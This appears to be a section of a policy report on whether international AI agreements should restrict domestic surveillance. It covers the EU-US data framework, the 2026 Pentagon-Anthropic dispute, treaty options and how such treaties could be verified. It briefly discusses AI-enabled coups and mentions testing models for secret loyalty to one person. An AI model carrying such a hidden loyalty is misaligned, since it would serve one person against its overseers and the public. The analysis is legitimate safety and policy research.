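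In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits American agencies' interception of communications to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, whatever the person's nationality. It also lets Europeans complain to their national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to an official in the US intelligence community. The complainant can appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can order an agency to delete data. Complainants never learn whether they were under surveillance, because every reply says only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The European Commission accepted these safeguards in July 2023.

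This is a real concession on some of the most secret work a state does, and it was obtained without foreign inspections. The complaints system also comes close to what Daley calls filterability, since the outside complainant receives only an assurance about compliance. However, that assurance is only as reliable as the judges, who are Americans appointed by the Attorney General.

The concession has held up fairly well so far, but it is weakly secured. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice that autumn. In January 2025 President Trump had removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that was supposed to review the new safeguards, leaving it without a quorum. A president could also revoke the order unilaterally. The Commission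 could then suspend the arrangement, so the original threat would remain.

The EU-US data transfer arrangement has a major gap as a precedent for limiting domestic surveillance. European courts were protecting Europeans, and the complaints procedure is open only to people in countries that the United States has approved. The arrangement does nothing for an American whose data an agency buys from a broker. The EU also does not fully apply the same test to its own members' intelligence services, as American officials have pointed out for years.

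The same condition has worked less well on China. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million because the company had not shown that Europeans' data had equivalent protection when staff in China viewed it. TikTok appealed, and pointed to its plan to spend €12 billion on keeping European data in Europe. Moving the data is a good outcome for Europeans, but it did nothing for Chinese citizens because it gave Beijing no reason to change its surveillance laws.

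### Whether repression belongs in a safety agreement

People who want an AI safety agreement to cover domestic surveillance argue that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe comparable to losing control of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, notes that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and clerks can lose a file. If AI systems do this work and obey one person, that check disappears. Cheap surveillance removes another check, because opponents can't organise if the government reads every message.

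This argument also gives foreigners a stake, which they mostly lack in how another country treats its prisoners. A small group that seized a state with the most advanced AI could abandon any treaty its predecessors had signed.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called on democracies to draw hard lines against their own abuses. He argued that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers listed mass surveillance and social scoring among the uses that could be restricted, and cited the UNESCO recommendation as evidence that states already agreed. Less than a month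 before the deadline, governments have not settled on any such limits.

The evidence of agreement is weaker than the organisers suggest. Governments accepted UNESCO's wording because it did not bind them, and the European texts, which have legal force, contain a weaker version of the same idea.

The main objection to covering domestic surveillance is sovereignty. The UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and many governments regard policing as the clearest example. Human-rights treaties have narrowed this principle, but only for states that chose to join them.

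A more practical objection is that the clause could prevent an agreement. Suppose a safety agreement has a 30% chance of attracting both the United States and China, and a surveillance clause cuts this to 10%. With these invented numbers, the clause is worth including only if it would make the agreement more than three times as valuable. Someone who expects AI-enabled dictatorship to be the largest risk could still favor the clause, but someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would reject it and want a narrow treaty soon.

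The Cold War offers some support for the narrow treaty. The superpowers kept human rights out of their missile agreements and made promises on human rights separately, in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. The two sides might never have signed SALT II if it had also covered Soviet policing.

Democracies, like autocracies, have surveillance programs to protect. British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live recognition cameras in 2024, and the United States lets its agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, which also captures some Americans' messages. A ban loose enough for Britain and the United States to sign would probably be loose enough for China to sign too.

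### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fell out with one of its AI suppliers, partly over domestic surveillance. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the following facts as undisputed. The terms of use for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

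In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

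In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to accept a promise to obey the law as enough. He explained that American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, later told a court much the same about the gaps in existing law. Others see Anthropic's limits as a private veto. Joel Thayer, quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to block lawful operations.

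On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws, with conflicting results so far.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the label while the case continued |
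| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims, finding unlawful retaliation for its criticism of the government |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the label by two votes to one |

In its April order, the appeals court described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for the label (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026). The September majority accepted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had earlier called the label "a spectacular overreach" (Courthouse News). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear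 the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

The contract matters more than the lawsuits for an international agreement. The department had accepted a limit that nobody could check, then punished its supplier rather than keep the limit. A government that won't keep an unverified promise to an American company seems very unlikely to make a verified one to China.

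The dispute with Anthropic is good evidence about the administration in office in 2026, but weaker evidence about what the United States could ever sign. The government never announced a plan for mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute also covered autonomous weapons, so nobody can say which limit it minded more. It said it objected to a company making the decision. A treaty would be the government's own choice and would bind its rivals as well. If Congress then wrote the treaty into American law, a contract for "all lawful uses" would automatically exclude the uses the treaty banned. The American security establishment is also divided, since former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

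### Four ways to cover surveillance

Governments could ban particular surveillance uses of AI, apply general safety rules to police systems too, write a separate human-rights treaty, or attach conditions to the chips, models and data that surveillance needs. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Route | Who might take part | Can outsiders check it? | Likely effect on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
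| Ban on named uses | European and some other democracies, and more states if intelligence agencies stay exempt | Only by seeing watch lists and case files | Large where courts enforce it, small elsewhere |
| Safety rules for every powerful model | Possibly the United States and China | Fairly well, for the number and general use of chips | Small |
| Separate human-rights treaty | Perhaps half the world, without several great powers | Through complaints, court cases and visits | Slow, and mostly in open societies |
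| Conditions on chips, models or data | Suppliers, with no signature needed from the target | Deliveries yes, use seldom | Moderate where the target has no other supplier |

The AI Act is the obvious template for banning named uses of AI, and it works because European courts and regulators have authority over the police. Even so, the Act limits regulators' access to police secrets. When a police force builds its own high-risk system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only regulators with security clearance may see them. This is managed access within one country, where police and regulators answer to the same courts. An international version would need foreigners with clearance to read another state's police files, and it is hard to think of a government that would agree.

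The definitions are also easy to work around. Police could avoid a ban on live recognition by waiting a few minutes and searching the recording. To prevent this, the AI Act counts searches "without a significant delay" as live, but an inspector would then have to establish when each search took place. Police could avoid a ban on predictions based "solely" on profiling by adding a token human reviewer.

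A treaty could cover police AI without mentioning surveillance. If it had no national security exemption, its rules on training, testing and chip registers would apply to police models just as they applied to commercial ones. This is the route the great powers are most likely to accept because it would not restrict surveillance itself, but that also limits its value.

Suppose a police ministry declares a data centre with 2,000 AI chips. Inspectors read the serial numbers, confirm the count and fit a meter to the power cable, which shows no large training run. The chips are comparing faces from 100,000 street cameras with a watch list of 50,000 people, including robbery suspects and missing children. The ministry then replaces everyone on the list with 50,000 journalists, trade unionists and members of a religious minority. The chips still turn each face into a string of numbers and compare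 it with 50,000 others, so the chip count, power readings and volume of traffic stay the same. If inspectors re-ran a sample of the jobs, the results would match the ministry's log, because the ministry logged them honestly.

The ministry could therefore admit these inspectors without revealing whom it watches, and they could certify full compliance while the ministry hunted down journalists. To detect such abuse, they would need a list of the people being watched and the reason for watching each one. Giving this list to a foreign government would itself be a serious invasion of privacy and could endanger the people on it.

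Cryptography might help a little. A judge could sign an authorisation for each name on a surveillance list, and the ministry could prove that every entry had a valid signature without revealing the names. This would catch police who added names without a judge's approval. It would not help where the problem is worst, in countries whose judges sign whatever they are given.

Safety rules based on computing power would also miss most surveillance models. Training a face recognition system on 50 million photographs, with 20 passes through them at about 7×10<sup>10</sup> operations each, takes

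50 million × 20 × 7×10<sup>10</sup> = 7×10<sup>19</sup> operations

This is less than a hundredth of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the threshold below which Scher and colleagues' strict draft requires no oversight. The rules would have more effect on mass analysis of communications, which benefits from stronger models, and on the risk of a coup. For example, testers could check whether a model is secretly loyal to one person, which would be as worthwhile for a police model as for any other.

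**A separate human-rights treaty.** Human-rights law already covers surveillance for national security. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exempt it, so a government must justify each interference with privacy as lawful and necessary. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked proper safeguards. Britain had already replaced the law by then, partly because of the scandal that led to the case. The AI convention could have followed this model, and its preamble expressly allows for further agreements on particular issues.

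Courts can also rule on surveillance without inspectors when a victim comes forward. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police arrested him a few days later, apparently after finding him with face recognition. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology, so he could not prove they had used it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had from the circumstances and from Russia's failure to deny it, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction, and the ruling did not protect other passengers.

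Glukhin knew about his arrest, but most people under mass surveillance never find out they are being watched, so a treaty that depends on complaints will not bring their cases to light. Inspections like the visits made to places of detention could fill part of this gap, since experts could ask to see a police control room and how officers add names to a watch list. But the states that matter most for surveillance would probably not join, just as they have not joined the UN's treaty on detention visits.

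A treaty that governments ignore can still have some use. Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow in 1976 to report violations of the Helsinki promises. The authorities jailed many of its members, but Western governments could then raise its reports at every follow-up meeting. Historians disagree about how much this weakened the Soviet system.

A state can put conditions on access to its chips, models or data without the target first signing an agreement, but the target has to want what the state controls. The United States changed its surveillance rules because American companies needed European data. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, over surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. The restrictions made it harder for them to buy American chips, but the companies stayed in business and China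 had a further reason to make its own chips.

An older example went worse. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on free emigration. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with Washington in January 1975, and the number of Jews it allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The demand was public and the reward was modest, so giving in would have looked humiliating and gained Moscow little. The European court's demand was legal and technical, it affected powerful companies, and the White House could present its response as a trade deal. If these differences explain the results, conditions on AI exports would work best when they are specific, come from a court or regulator, and offer something large in return.

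Sellers would also struggle to check what a buyer did after the sale. As with the ministry's data centre, a chip maker can find out where a chip is but not whose face it is being used to match. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests and cut off a customer. It loses that ability when it hands the model over to a government's classified network, where Anthropic could see nothing. Security agencies will want their models on such networks.
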